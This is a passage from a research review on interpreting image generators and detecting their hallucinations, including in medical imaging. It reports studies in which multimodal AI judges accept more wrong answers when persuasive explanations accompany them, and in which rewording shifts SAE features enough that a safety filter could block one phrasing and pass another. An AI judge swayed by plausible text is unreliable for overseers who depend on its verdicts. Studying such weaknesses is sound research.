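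Their argument uses the Wiener filter, which is the best denoiser that only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. It divides an image into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that tend to vary together in the training data. It then keeps a share of each component that depends on its signal-to-noise ratio:

share kept = SNR / (SNR + 1)

The filter keeps 90 per cent of a pattern whose variance is nine times that of the noise, but only 20 per cent of one whose variance is a quarter of the noise's. In varied photographs, nearby pixels have similar colours, so the filter mostly combines neighbouring pixels. In centred portraits, the pixels of one eye also help to predict those of the other. Trained networks behaved similarly. They were sensitive to nearby pixels on the varied photographs of CIFAR-10, while on CelebA-HQ their sensitivity linked distant facial features.

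The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers altered the correlations between pixels in the training images, using changes too small to see. When the network was trained on these images, its sensitivity followed the new correlations, even when they formed an arbitrary, non-local pattern.

The Wiener filter also matched a trained U-Net's output better than earlier analytic models, including the one by Kamb and Ganguli. Putting regions derived from the data into the patch formula worked even better, and removed the need to measure the patch size in a trained network. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture's main role is to capture locality patterns already in the data.

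Other work extends the patch approach. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also imitates trained networks by combining local denoisers, and *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) treats the denoiser of Lukoianov and colleagues as one member of a broader family.

The explanation for extra limbs holds whether the architecture or the training data makes the network local, because it requires only that the network be local late in denoising. The remedy might depend on the cause, though. Adding attention should help if the architecture is responsible. But if the data is responsible, a network with attention could still learn to be local, and a developer might need to change the training data or add an objective that rewards the correct number of limbs.

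### Predicting failures in current models

Recent detectors for text-to-image models mostly use cross-attention. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) examines a FLUX transformer at step 5 of generation. The attention map for the word naming an object quickly becomes compact when the model will draw that object successfully, but tends to stay scattered when it will fail. A small convolutional network uses such maps to predict the quality of the finished picture.

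*Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that extracts the objects named in the prompt and pauses generation at a chosen step. It then collects each object's attention map, the predicted final image and a CLIP embedding of the object's name. Another network uses these signals to predict whether every object will appear and whether generation should continue. The method relies only partly on the model's internals, since the predicted image is an early version of the output.

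Both methods are better at detecting missing objects than impossible details. A compact map for "hand" may show that a hand is forming, but it doesn't show how many fingers the hand has. Detecting a wrong number of fingers would require either a probe trained on finger counts or a signal like the unstable predictions that Aithal and colleagues measured.

None of these results shows that an internal signal catches more failures than a separate vision model that checks the finished picture. Bernold and colleagues present their word-relevance scores as a more transparent alternative to CLIP scores, but do not measure which catches more failures. Aithal and colleagues use random removal as the baseline in their retraining experiments. Image-reconstruction models can also invent detail when measurements are missing. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) locates risky regions in these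 models' outputs by comparing them with correct images, without using activations.

A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same human-labelled images, with each set to reject the same share of good ones. It would also test them together, because an internal signal that is less accurate overall could still be valuable if it caught failures that the vision model missed.

The clearer advantage of early detection is that it saves computation. If generation takes 28 steps and half the pictures fail, producing one good picture takes an average of 56 steps without early detection. If a detector at step 5 stops 80 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the good pictures, the average falls to about 41 steps, a saving of about a quarter. One in five of the finished pictures is still faulty, so the developer still needs to check them.

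## How can an explanation of an image model be tested?

Researchers can score a fault detector against pictures that people have labelled. They can't score an explanation in the same way, because nobody has a list of the true reasons for what a network does. They use indirect tests instead, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. People find the explanation convincing.
2. The explanation changes when random weights replace the ones the model learned.
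3. Interventions on the model have the effect that the explanation predicts.
4. The explanation predicts what the model does with new inputs.
5. The explanation helps with a practical task more than a simpler method does.

The last test measures usefulness rather than truth. For example, copying the source picture back into an edit protects the background whether or not anyone understands the editing model.

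### Convincing people, and convincing other models

The word heatmaps that Tang and colleagues made for Stable Diffusion passed the first test because people rated them fairly highly. GPT-4o's captions for features in three of the four SDXL Turbo blocks failed it because the researchers judged them too poor to use.

Researchers increasingly leave such judgements to vision-language models, but a convincing explanation can mislead them too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 of these models to accept or reject answers to questions about pictures, including charts and medical images. The judges saw the picture but not the correct answer. The team varied only the explanation that came with each answer.

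| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Cai and colleagues define the "correct rejection rate" as the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the "incorrect rejection rate" as the share of right answers that it rejects. A good judge has a high correct rejection rate and a low incorrect rejection rate. Explanations lowered both rates, so the judges became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

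Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½·[z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers c from about −0.46 to −0.84 but raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge and found a clear shift in c but no clear change in average d′. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift in c. It fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

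Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93.2 per cent correctly themselves, but these explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent. Explanations borrowed from other questions made the judges reject more answers, so extra text alone was not enough to persuade them. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw a supporting explanation.

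This study tested explanations of answers about existing pictures, not of image generators, but it still gives reason to be wary when a vision-language model approves the name of a feature. Researchers who use such a model as a judge should include some names they know to be wrong and report how many it accepts.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an image classifier seems to rely on. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the classifier's score S with respect to the input x:

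E(x) = ∂S/∂x

If S = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient map is (3, 1). Replacing the weights with −1 and 2 changes the map to (−1, 2), so the gradient passes the test.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, a related method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed the test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

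Looking at the maps was a poor way to run the test. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The sizes of the map's values still matched those in the original map, but their signs soon became unrelated to the original signs. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the map takes on the shapes in the picture regardless of what the network computes.

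The team also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. If a saliency map for a CT scan looked the same whether the classifier was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Whether a method fails the weight test depends partly on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. This time guided backpropagation passed: it highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In a picture with only one prominent object, a faithful map may look like an edge map.

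Some methods used on image generators pass a similar test. The foreground probes that Chen and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion worked far better than probes trained on a copy with random weights. The usual scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are worse at distinguishing trained networks from random ones, at least in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well it could use the descriptions to recognise text that activated each feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

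A possible reason is that a random network preserves patterns already present in its input, and an SAE can find them. One difference was that features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers, while those in random networks continued to respond to one word or a few. An equivalent check for an image generator would be to train an SAE on an untrained U-Net or transformer and name its features by the same procedure.

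Researchers can also randomise the explanation and leave the model alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to a random starting point. The cosine similarity had to be at least 0.8, which let training determine up to 36 per cent of each direction's squared length. On a test of editing facts in a language model, these SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. When the directions could not move at all, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learned directions therefore seem to help with editing, but the test barely distinguishes limited training from full training.

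### Interventions and predictions

NeMo passed the intervention test because switching off the neurons it selected nearly stopped Stable Diffusion from copying, while switching off random neurons made little difference. SDXL Turbo's pavilion feature failed because strengthening it did not change the picture as expected. As Xu and colleagues note, research on language models has also found that features that respond to a concept do not always produce it.

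A successful intervention supports only the claim that it tests. The neurons that NeMo identified did trigger copying, but the images remained elsewhere in the model, and only new inputs revealed this. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is therefore a harder test. Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory closely predicted individual images from small convolutional networks. The captions for SDXL Turbo's layout features did much worse at predicting when those features would be active. For data attribution, the linear datamodeling score is the corresponding test of prediction.

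One test is to change an input slightly and check whether the explanation changes. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, using SAEs and a related kind of network on five families of language models. In one example, a slight rewording changed the most active features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. A safety system that relied on those features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

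The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If two sets of 20 share n features, the index is n/(40 − n). For GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym gave an average index of 0.37 across layers, which corresponds to about 11 shared features. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13, or fewer than five. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were more stable, at 0.78 for synonyms and 0.54 for rephrasing.

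These changes don't prove that the features were unfaithful, because the model may itself have treated the two sentences differently. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between an SAE and the activations it is meant to reproduce. Their method proves that, for every activation h in a region around the original,

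max |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ

where the maximum is over the individual numbers in the activation. Ordinary tests check only the inputs that someone tried, whereas this bound covers the whole region. Retraining an SAE with the bound in mind reduced δ by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay the same. The guarantees apply to one layer at a time and to small language models. For an image generator, a practical first step would be to check whether an explanation holds up when the prompt is paraphrased or the starting noise changes.

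An explanation can also change while the model and the input stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of 131,000 features appeared in more than one of these SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

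### Comparison with simpler methods

An explanation method can be tested against a simpler one, and this comparison often shows that a complicated method is less useful than it seemed. In data attribution, D-TRAK outscored NDA, a simple method that doesn't use the generative model, but TRAK did not.

SAEs had a similar setback in language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two sizes of Gemma 2 towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result. It found that SAEs could come close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, if the researchers used labelled examples to select and name the features. The poor result therefore came partly from choosing the wrong features,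 although needing labels removes one of the main attractions of SAEs.

*SAEBench* (2025) tests SAEs for language models with eight measures, from how interpretable their features are to how well they help remove knowledge from a model. Better scores on the measures that researchers usually report did not reliably lead to better practical performance. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, scored slightly worse on the usual measures but were much better at keeping different properties separate.

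Benchmark scores also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of the *SAEBench* tests. It repeats each test with five random seeds to see how much the score varies. It then trains SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and checks whether a higher score means an SAE has found more of those features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows why tests with known features are useful. Each of its artificial activations has 100 dimensions and combines about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. If SAEs behave this way on real models, they are most likely to miss rare features, which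 might include those that cause rare faults.

### A worked case: D-Scope

*D-Scope* (September 2026) is among the most thorough evaluations of SAEs for image generators. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two small diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which each have about 600 million weights and can make a picture in one step. They used five layers of each model, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Every SAE had 18,432 features.

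One of these SAEs explained 99.97 per cent of the variance in its layer's activations, which is almost perfect by the usual standard, yet it used only 1.5 per cent of its features, or about 276. The researchers also checked 184 of its features, and only about one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures.

Part of the reason may be that their measure of explained variance pools all the numbers in the activations, so constant differences between channels count as variance. Suppose one channel is always near 100 and another near 0, and each varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled variance is 50² + 1 = 2,501. A reconstruction that always returns 100 and 0 leaves a variance of 1, so it explains 99.96% of the total even though it is the same for every picture. In every matched comparison, more of the SAE's features were in use when its offset started at the average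 activation, which removes much of the constant difference between channels.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether they could use the features to control a picture. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different picture. They converted the patches to vectors with SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text, and averaged the vectors. A user can type "red dress" and retrieve the feature whose average is closest to those words.

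The feature that best matches "red dress" may be a feature for dresses. Suppose the vector for "dress" is (1, 0) and the vector for "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). A dress feature at (1, 0) then scores 0.8 against "red dress", while a red feature at (0, 1) scores 0.6. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" leaves (−0.2, 0.6), which favours the red feature. The team calls this contrastive retrieval.

To edit the picture, they generate it again from the same noise and add the feature's direction û inside an outline of the dress:

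h′ = h + ρ·R·û

R is the typical length of an activation at that step, so a strength ρ of 0.2 adds a vector one-fifth as long.

The benchmark tests 100 changes in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The reference method generates the target picture from a full description, then uses the average difference in activations between the target and the original. It can therefore draw on the target picture, while *D-Scope* is given only the user's words. Target gain is the increase in SigLIP 2's score for how well the edited region matches the request. Outside change is the LPIPS distance from the original in the rest of the picture. The table multiplies both by 1,000 and shows the SAE with the highest gain for each generator. SANA is the slower model that SANA-Sprint was derived from, and it reuses SANA-Sprint's SAEs.

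| Generator | Target gain, one feature | Target gain, reference | Share of reference | Outside change, one feature | Outside change, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 | 38.8 | 86% | 165.6 | 147.4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 | 29.0 | 78% | 54.3 | 59.5 |
| SANA | 30.0 | 34.8 | 86% | 242.0 | 219.2 |

A single feature did well given how little information the method had, but 86 per cent is the best result from 15 SAEs, and the averages were 79, 69 and 82 per cent. Changing colour or texture was easier than changing shape or state, such as opening an umbrella.

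Contrastive retrieval increased the average target gain for all 15 SAEs on all three generators, but it did not reliably reduce change outside the target. That change fell for 8 of the 15 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and 14 on Nitro-1-PixArt, but rose for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they choose a feature by the patches that activate it, while the side effects depend on how its direction affects later layers.

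The way they chose the strength also inflates the results. For every case and starting noise, they tried ten strengths and reported the one with the highest target gain. If a feature had no effect and its ten scores were independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the highest score would average about 7.7, and the feature would appear to work. Scores at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the true bias is probably smaller.

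The reference method had the same advantage, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias. If the true gains were 20 for the feature and 30 for the reference, the feature would achieve 67 per cent of the reference's gain. If selection added 7 to both, this would rise to 27/37, or 73 per cent. The test also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, set the strength and score the result, so any quirk in its scoring could favour the method at all three steps. A stricter test would set the strength on one set of cases, measure the gain on another with human judges or a different network, and put a random direction through the same procedure.

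Rewriting the prompt, a simpler method, produced a higher target gain on SANA-Sprint (37.9) and required no choice of strength, but it also produced a larger outside change (392.8). Using features therefore preserves the rest of the picture better. Part of that advantage may come from the outline, which another network supplies and which restricts where the feature acts. The benchmark does not include an instruction-based editor, the tool most users would try first.

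Two further experiments provide cleaner evidence. In one, the researchers used labelled pictures to find a feature associated with nudity, then tested it on 118 pictures of different scenes. Its AUROC was 0.980, which means that if one picture with nudity and one without are chosen at random, the first activates the feature more strongly 98 per cent of the time. The feature therefore passes the test of predicting new cases, though on a small set.

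In the other, they suppressed artistic styles by adjusting one feature for each style. With the best settings that preserved other content, a classifier no longer recognised the style in 53.8 per cent of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0 per cent of Nitro-1-PixArt's. When they adjusted a different style's feature instead, these figures fell to 3.5 and 1.2 per cent, so the effect was specific to the feature for each style.

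The classifier released with UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark used to test SAeUron, recognised styles in fewer than 10 per cent of these generators' unedited pictures. With it, a method that did nothing would have scored a removal rate of about 90 per cent. Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers and kept only the ten styles that these could recognise reliably.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these common benchmarks measures whether an explanation reduces the mistakes that an image generator makes on its own, such as drawing a hand with six fingers. RIEBench starts from pictures that already match their prompts. *D-Scope* measures changes that a user requests, and concept-removal tests measure whether the concept has disappeared.

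Testing whether an explanation helps engineers reduce an image model's errors would require a large set of natural failures and two groups of engineers with the same amount of time. One group would have the explanation, and the other would have the best simple alternative, such as checking every picture with a vision model and regenerating the failures. The test would compare how many errors remained in each group and how many good pictures each had discarded.

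Another limitation is the narrow range of models studied. The vast majority of models in the review by Lakhani and colleagues were U-Nets. Newer studies often use transformers such as FLUX.1, PixArt and Qwen-Image-Edit, but these have public weights, which most of the methods require. With a closed commercial model, outside researchers can usually only change the input and look at the resulting image. Work on memorisation still relies on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the SAEs in *D-Scope* come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

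Explanations of these models may not hold for others. When Xu and colleagues reused one of SANA-Sprint's SAEs on the closely related SANA, the target gain fell only from 31.7 to 28.8, but the outside change rose from 157.3 to 234.5. Lakhani and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning a model to perform better made attributions less faithful.

Findings may not hold when models differ more. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared small generative models of images with models of the same kind trained on tables of data. The internal pathways of the table models were about half as modular. More specific interventions correlated with better performance on later tasks, but only at 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. A developer who replaces or retrains a model would therefore need to test its explanations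 again.

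## Can interpretability make generated medical images safer to use?

Researchers have tested most explanations of image models on illustrations and everyday photographs, where a wrong detail is usually harmless. In a medical image, it can hide a tumour or suggest one that isn't there. Generative models are mainly used in medical imaging to reconstruct a patient's anatomy from a shortened or low-dose scan, and to create synthetic scans or edit real ones, for example to test diagnostic software.

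### Errors that no network can avoid

Suppose a scanner should measure two pixels but records only their sum. One patient's anatomy is (2, 0) and another's is (1, 1), so both give a reading of 2. The two images are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The distances from any returned image to these two add up to at least 1.41, so the error is at least 0.71 for one patient. The midpoint, (1.5, 0.5), limits the error to 0.71 for both, but it may not look like anyone's anatomy. If the method must return one of the two realistic images, the error is 1.41 whenever the patient has the other anatomy.

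This error has no cause inside the network. Better training can't remove it, because the reading doesn't contain the missing information.

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extend this reasoning to real imaging systems. They write a measurement as

y = f(x) + e

where x is the true image, f describes the scanner and e is noise smaller than a known limit ε. The feasible set of y contains every realistic image that could have produced it. The diameter of this set is the distance between its two most different images, and the largest diameter for any measurement is the worst-case kernel size. The worst-case error of any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network, is at least half the worst-case kernel size. In the two-pixel example, that is 0.71.

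The results on hallucinated details need two more conditions. The method must return realistic images, and its output must be consistent, which means that putting the output through f reproduces the measurement to within the noise. The definition of a hallucination also needs a size, η. A method hallucinates a detail at size η if its output is within η of the image with the false detail and at least η away from the true image. Three results follow:

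- A consistent method can hallucinate only details that change the measurement by 2ε or less. If the noise limit in the example is 0.1, changing (2, 0) to (1, 1) is possible because the sum stays the same. Changing it to (2, 0.5) is not.
- A method hallucinates a detail in patients who lack it exactly when it is too accurate for patients who have it. A method that always returns (1, 1) for a reading of 2 is perfect for one patient, and for that reason wrong for the other.
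- If a consistent method returns one image, or several that are almost the same, it hallucinates some detail for at least one possible patient. This holds for every η below half the diameter of the feasible set.

The third result also holds for inconsistent methods if noise barely changes their output. Developers often add noise during training to make a network more stable, but Iagaru and colleagues conclude that this does not protect against hallucinations. A method can avoid the problem by returning several clearly different reconstructions, or an average that is less accurate for everyone. Reducing the minimum error would require more informative measurements, for example from a longer scan.

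All these results depend on which images count as realistic and how distance is measured. A small lesion hardly affects the average error over a whole scan, so the researchers mostly measured distance within a region of interest.

### Details that a fast MRI scan can miss

In a small demonstration, Iagaru and colleagues trained the same type of network to sharpen blurred handwritten digits at three noise levels. Without noise, they found no hallucinations in the first 100 test images. With more noise, blurred versions of different digits became harder to tell apart, and the network made mistakes such as turning a 4 into a 9.

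They then studied brain MRI. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which describe how strong the coarse and fine patterns in the image are. A fast scan skips many of these frequencies, so it cannot detect a change made up entirely of skipped ones.

The researchers used this fact to test individual details. They took a detail such as a cyst from one scan, removed the part that a scan accelerated eightfold would record, and blended the rest into another patient's scan. If the result still looks like a real scan with a cyst, the accelerated scan cannot show whether the patient has one.

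A cyst near the pineal gland passed this test, as did added and removed blood vessels. None of these changes appeared in the images that a U-Net reconstructed from the simulated fast scans. If a patient had that cyst, the network would have shown a normal-looking brain. But a larger mass looked very different once the researchers had removed the recorded part. A fast scan would therefore contain some evidence of the mass, and a consistent method could not simply invent the original mass.

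This test lets a radiologist check one suspicious detail without knowing the true image. It requires a known, linear description of the scanner and a person to judge whether the altered scan looks realistic. An automatic search would be more convenient, but it failed on this collection of more than 16,500 brain slices because the researchers found no two whose fast measurements were close enough to treat as the same.

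To compare the theory with actual errors, the researchers created 2,000 pairs of scans by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, and kept 1,686 after quality checks. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, but was of the same order of magnitude.

New artefacts also appear in clinical use. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. It compared standard brain MRI with accelerated scans processed by Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method. Image quality was the same or better in 95.7 per cent of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8 per cent contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

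The 84.8 per cent figure counts sequences with any new artefact, not wrong diagnoses, and it doesn't separate the network's effect from the faster scan's. But it shows that an image can look better overall while containing new errors, so asking radiologists to rate image quality is a poor way to find hallucinations.

### Comparing small patches with a full scan

If a complete scan of the same patient exists, a developer can look for hallucinations by comparing the generated image with it. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate this, counting both invented and missing structures as hallucinations. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the paper does not represent the agency's policy.

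Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), compares small patches because one false detail has little effect on a score for the whole image. It works as follows:

1. Take matching patches from the reconstruction and the reference image.
2. Split each patch into rings of spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine, and calculate how well the two patches agree in each ring.
3. Find the frequency at which the agreement drops to a set level, which was 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI.
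4. Flag the patch if this frequency is at or below a second threshold.

The agreement in one ring is

FRC = Σ f̂₁·f̂₂* / √(Σ|f̂₁|² · Σ|f̂₂|²)

where f̂₁ and f̂₂ are the frequency components of the two patches, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and each sum runs over the ring. Suppose a ring has two components, which are 3 and 4 in the reference. If they are 4 and 3 in the reconstruction, the agreement is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If they are 4 and −3, it is 0.

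The second threshold comes from patches already identified as hallucinated, either by experts or using imaging theory. If agreement in three such patches drops to the set level at frequencies of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.33, the threshold is just above 0.33. The method would then flag a new patch if its agreement drops to that level at 0.30, but not if it does so at 0.45.

Kc and colleagues first trained GANs to enlarge CT images fourfold, using images processed with a smooth filter, and tested them on both smooth and sharp images. For MRI, they took a U-Net trained on scans of adults and tested it on four brain scans of children. A higher PSNR means greater pixel accuracy over the whole image.

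| Test images | Method | PSNR | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth | First GAN | 36.74 | 3.7% |
| CT, smooth | Newer GAN | 39.93 | 4.2% |
| CT, sharp | First GAN | 33.72 | 6.5% |
| CT, sharp | Newer GAN | 36.05 | 7.5% |
| MRI, full scan | Standard calculation | 30.54 | 1.0% |
| MRI, one-third of the data | Standard calculation | 27.67 | 30.6% |
| MRI, one-third of the data | U-Net | 28.18 | 21.9% |
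| MRI, one-third of the data | Total variation (no neural network) | 28.13 | 21.4% |

The newer GAN had a better PSNR than the first, but more of its patches were flagged. Both GANs did worse on the unfamiliar sharp images. The U-Net did better than the standard calculation on a fast MRI scan, but its result was far worse than that from a full scan. Total variation, a conventional method that favours images with few abrupt changes, did about as well as the U-Net, so these errors are not specific to neural networks.

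Some of the flagged errors could have clinical consequences. In one CT image, a GAN gave an area of fat the density of air, and radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places. In another, it generated two loops of bowel where the patient had one.

The percentages include patches with faults other than invented detail. On the smooth images, the method flagged 36.8 per cent of patches produced by simple bicubic enlargement, which mainly blurs a CT image. It also flags most patches in images with conventional faults such as streaks. A developer therefore has to inspect the flagged patches to find out what went wrong.

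The researchers also did not check sFRC's accuracy against a full set of expert labels. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged MRI patches found some anomaly in the great majority. But sFRC missed some visible errors, and the researchers say false alarms could explain the newer GAN's higher rate. The five CT images they used to set the threshold also came from the same patient as the test images.

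The threshold can change what sFRC flags. In another CT test, a state-of-the-art method reconstructed an image from 36 X-ray views. With the threshold at about 32 per cent of the finest frequency the pixels can represent, sFRC flagged nothing. When the researchers raised the threshold to 48 per cent and used smaller patches, sFRC flagged several areas. A comparison with the full scan confirmed errors in those areas, including changes to the bowel wall.

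sFRC needs a reference image, so it is a tool for testing a method before hospitals use it, not for checking a patient's fast scan.

### Checking a CT image against its measurements

A hospital always has the measurements from which an image was reconstructed, and these can rule out some errors. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (Gätzner and Kirschner, 2026) uses the measurements to define a set of images that contains the true image with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

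A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and counts the photons that reach the detector. The expected count falls exponentially with the amount of absorbing material along the ray, and the actual count varies randomly around it. For any proposed image x, a program can therefore calculate the probability of the observed counts. The negative log-likelihood adds this up over the first t views:

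L_t(x) = −Σ log p(y_s | x)

Here y_s is the set of counts from view s. A lower value means that the image fits the measurements better. The confidence set contains every image with

L_t(x) ≤ β_t + log(1/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of excluding the true image. To calculate β_t, the program reconstructs an image from the views collected so far, uses it to predict the next view, and repeats this throughout the scan:

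β_t = −Σ log p(y_s | x̂_{s−1})

The image x̂_{s−1} uses only views before s. Better predictions give a smaller β_t and therefore a smaller set.

The guarantee comes from a ratio, the probability of the counts under these predictions divided by their probability under the true image. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next view always equals its current value. The set excludes the true image only if the ratio exceeds 1/δ, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most δ.

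For one ray, an image with a lesion might predict 90 photons and the same image without it 100. If the detector counts 91, the negative log-likelihood is only 0.41 higher for the image without the lesion. Over ten such rays, the difference adds up to 4.1, which exceeds the log(1/δ) of 3.0 for δ = 0.05. The set would then exclude the image without the lesion if β_t equalled the negative log-likelihood of the image with it.

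The guarantee holds for any reconstruction method and requires no understanding of the network, since a poor network only makes the set larger. For a diffusion model, the program averages the probability over several sampled images, so one accurate sample can keep β_t low even if the others are wrong.

Gätzner and Kirschner tested the method on simulated scans of lungs, computer chips and composite materials, using 100 test images of each. With δ set at 0.05, the sets excluded the true image less than 5 per cent of the time for every reconstruction method, and the diffusion model gave the smallest sets.

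Even these sets can be large. On the chip images at the highest X-ray intensity, β_t for the diffusion model exceeded the true image's negative log-likelihood by about 44,000 on average, so a wrong image stayed in the set unless it fitted the measurements worse than the true image by more than about that amount. For filtered backprojection, a standard method, the margin was 1.6 million. The diffusion model's margin was small enough to exclude most chip images rotated by one degree. A small false nodule in a lung may be harder to exclude, because it affects only the rays that pass through it, whereas a rotation affects a large share of them.

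The researchers also used the sets to detect hallucinations, which they defined as sampled images outside the set. Samples inside the set had clearly higher PSNR than those outside it. This shows the check can reject inaccurate images, but not that it can find a specific false structure.

The check also can't detect a detail that leaves the measurements unchanged. In the two-pixel example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) fit the reading equally well, so the set includes both or neither. At most, it can show the doctor that both are possible. The researchers turned their sets into maps of each pixel's uncertainty, but the safest version gave very wide ranges. A narrower version, based on diffusion samples, still covered most true pixel values in the tests, though the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to it.

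The guarantee also assumes that the equations for the scanner are correct. In the simulations, they were correct except for a difference in resolution. A real scan may involve patient movement or other effects that the equations leave out. Gätzner and Kirschner call for further validation before medical use.

### What could a network's activations add?

A detector that uses a reconstruction network's activations could check a patient's scan without a reference image, but it cannot recover information that the scanner never recorded. If two patients' scans produce the same measurements, a network with no random component has the same activations for both, so no probe or sparse autoencoder can distinguish them. A diffusion model's starting noise doesn't help, because it contains no information about the patient.

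The table compares this type of detector with the other checks.

| Check | Reference scan needed | Details that contradict the measurements | Details that the measurements cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| sFRC | Yes | Can flag them | Can flag them |
| CT confidence set | No | Can flag them if the mismatch is large | Cannot tell whether they are real |
| Pasting test for MRI | No | Flags inconsistent reconstructions | Can show that an alternative is possible |
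| Detector based on activations | No | Might flag them | Might flag the risk, but cannot tell whether they are real |

A direct calculation can detect details that contradict the measurements, so an activation-based detector would be worth using only if it were faster or more sensitive. It would also need labelled examples and new tests after each change to the network.

When the measurements cannot confirm a detail, a detector could at least flag it as a guess, for example by using the unstable predictions that Aithal and colleagues linked to mode interpolation. A simpler approach is to generate several reconstructions from the same measurements and see where they differ. Iagaru and colleagues caution that these differences are a reliable guide only if the samples are realistic, and if a model produces the same false detail every time, the comparison will not reveal it.

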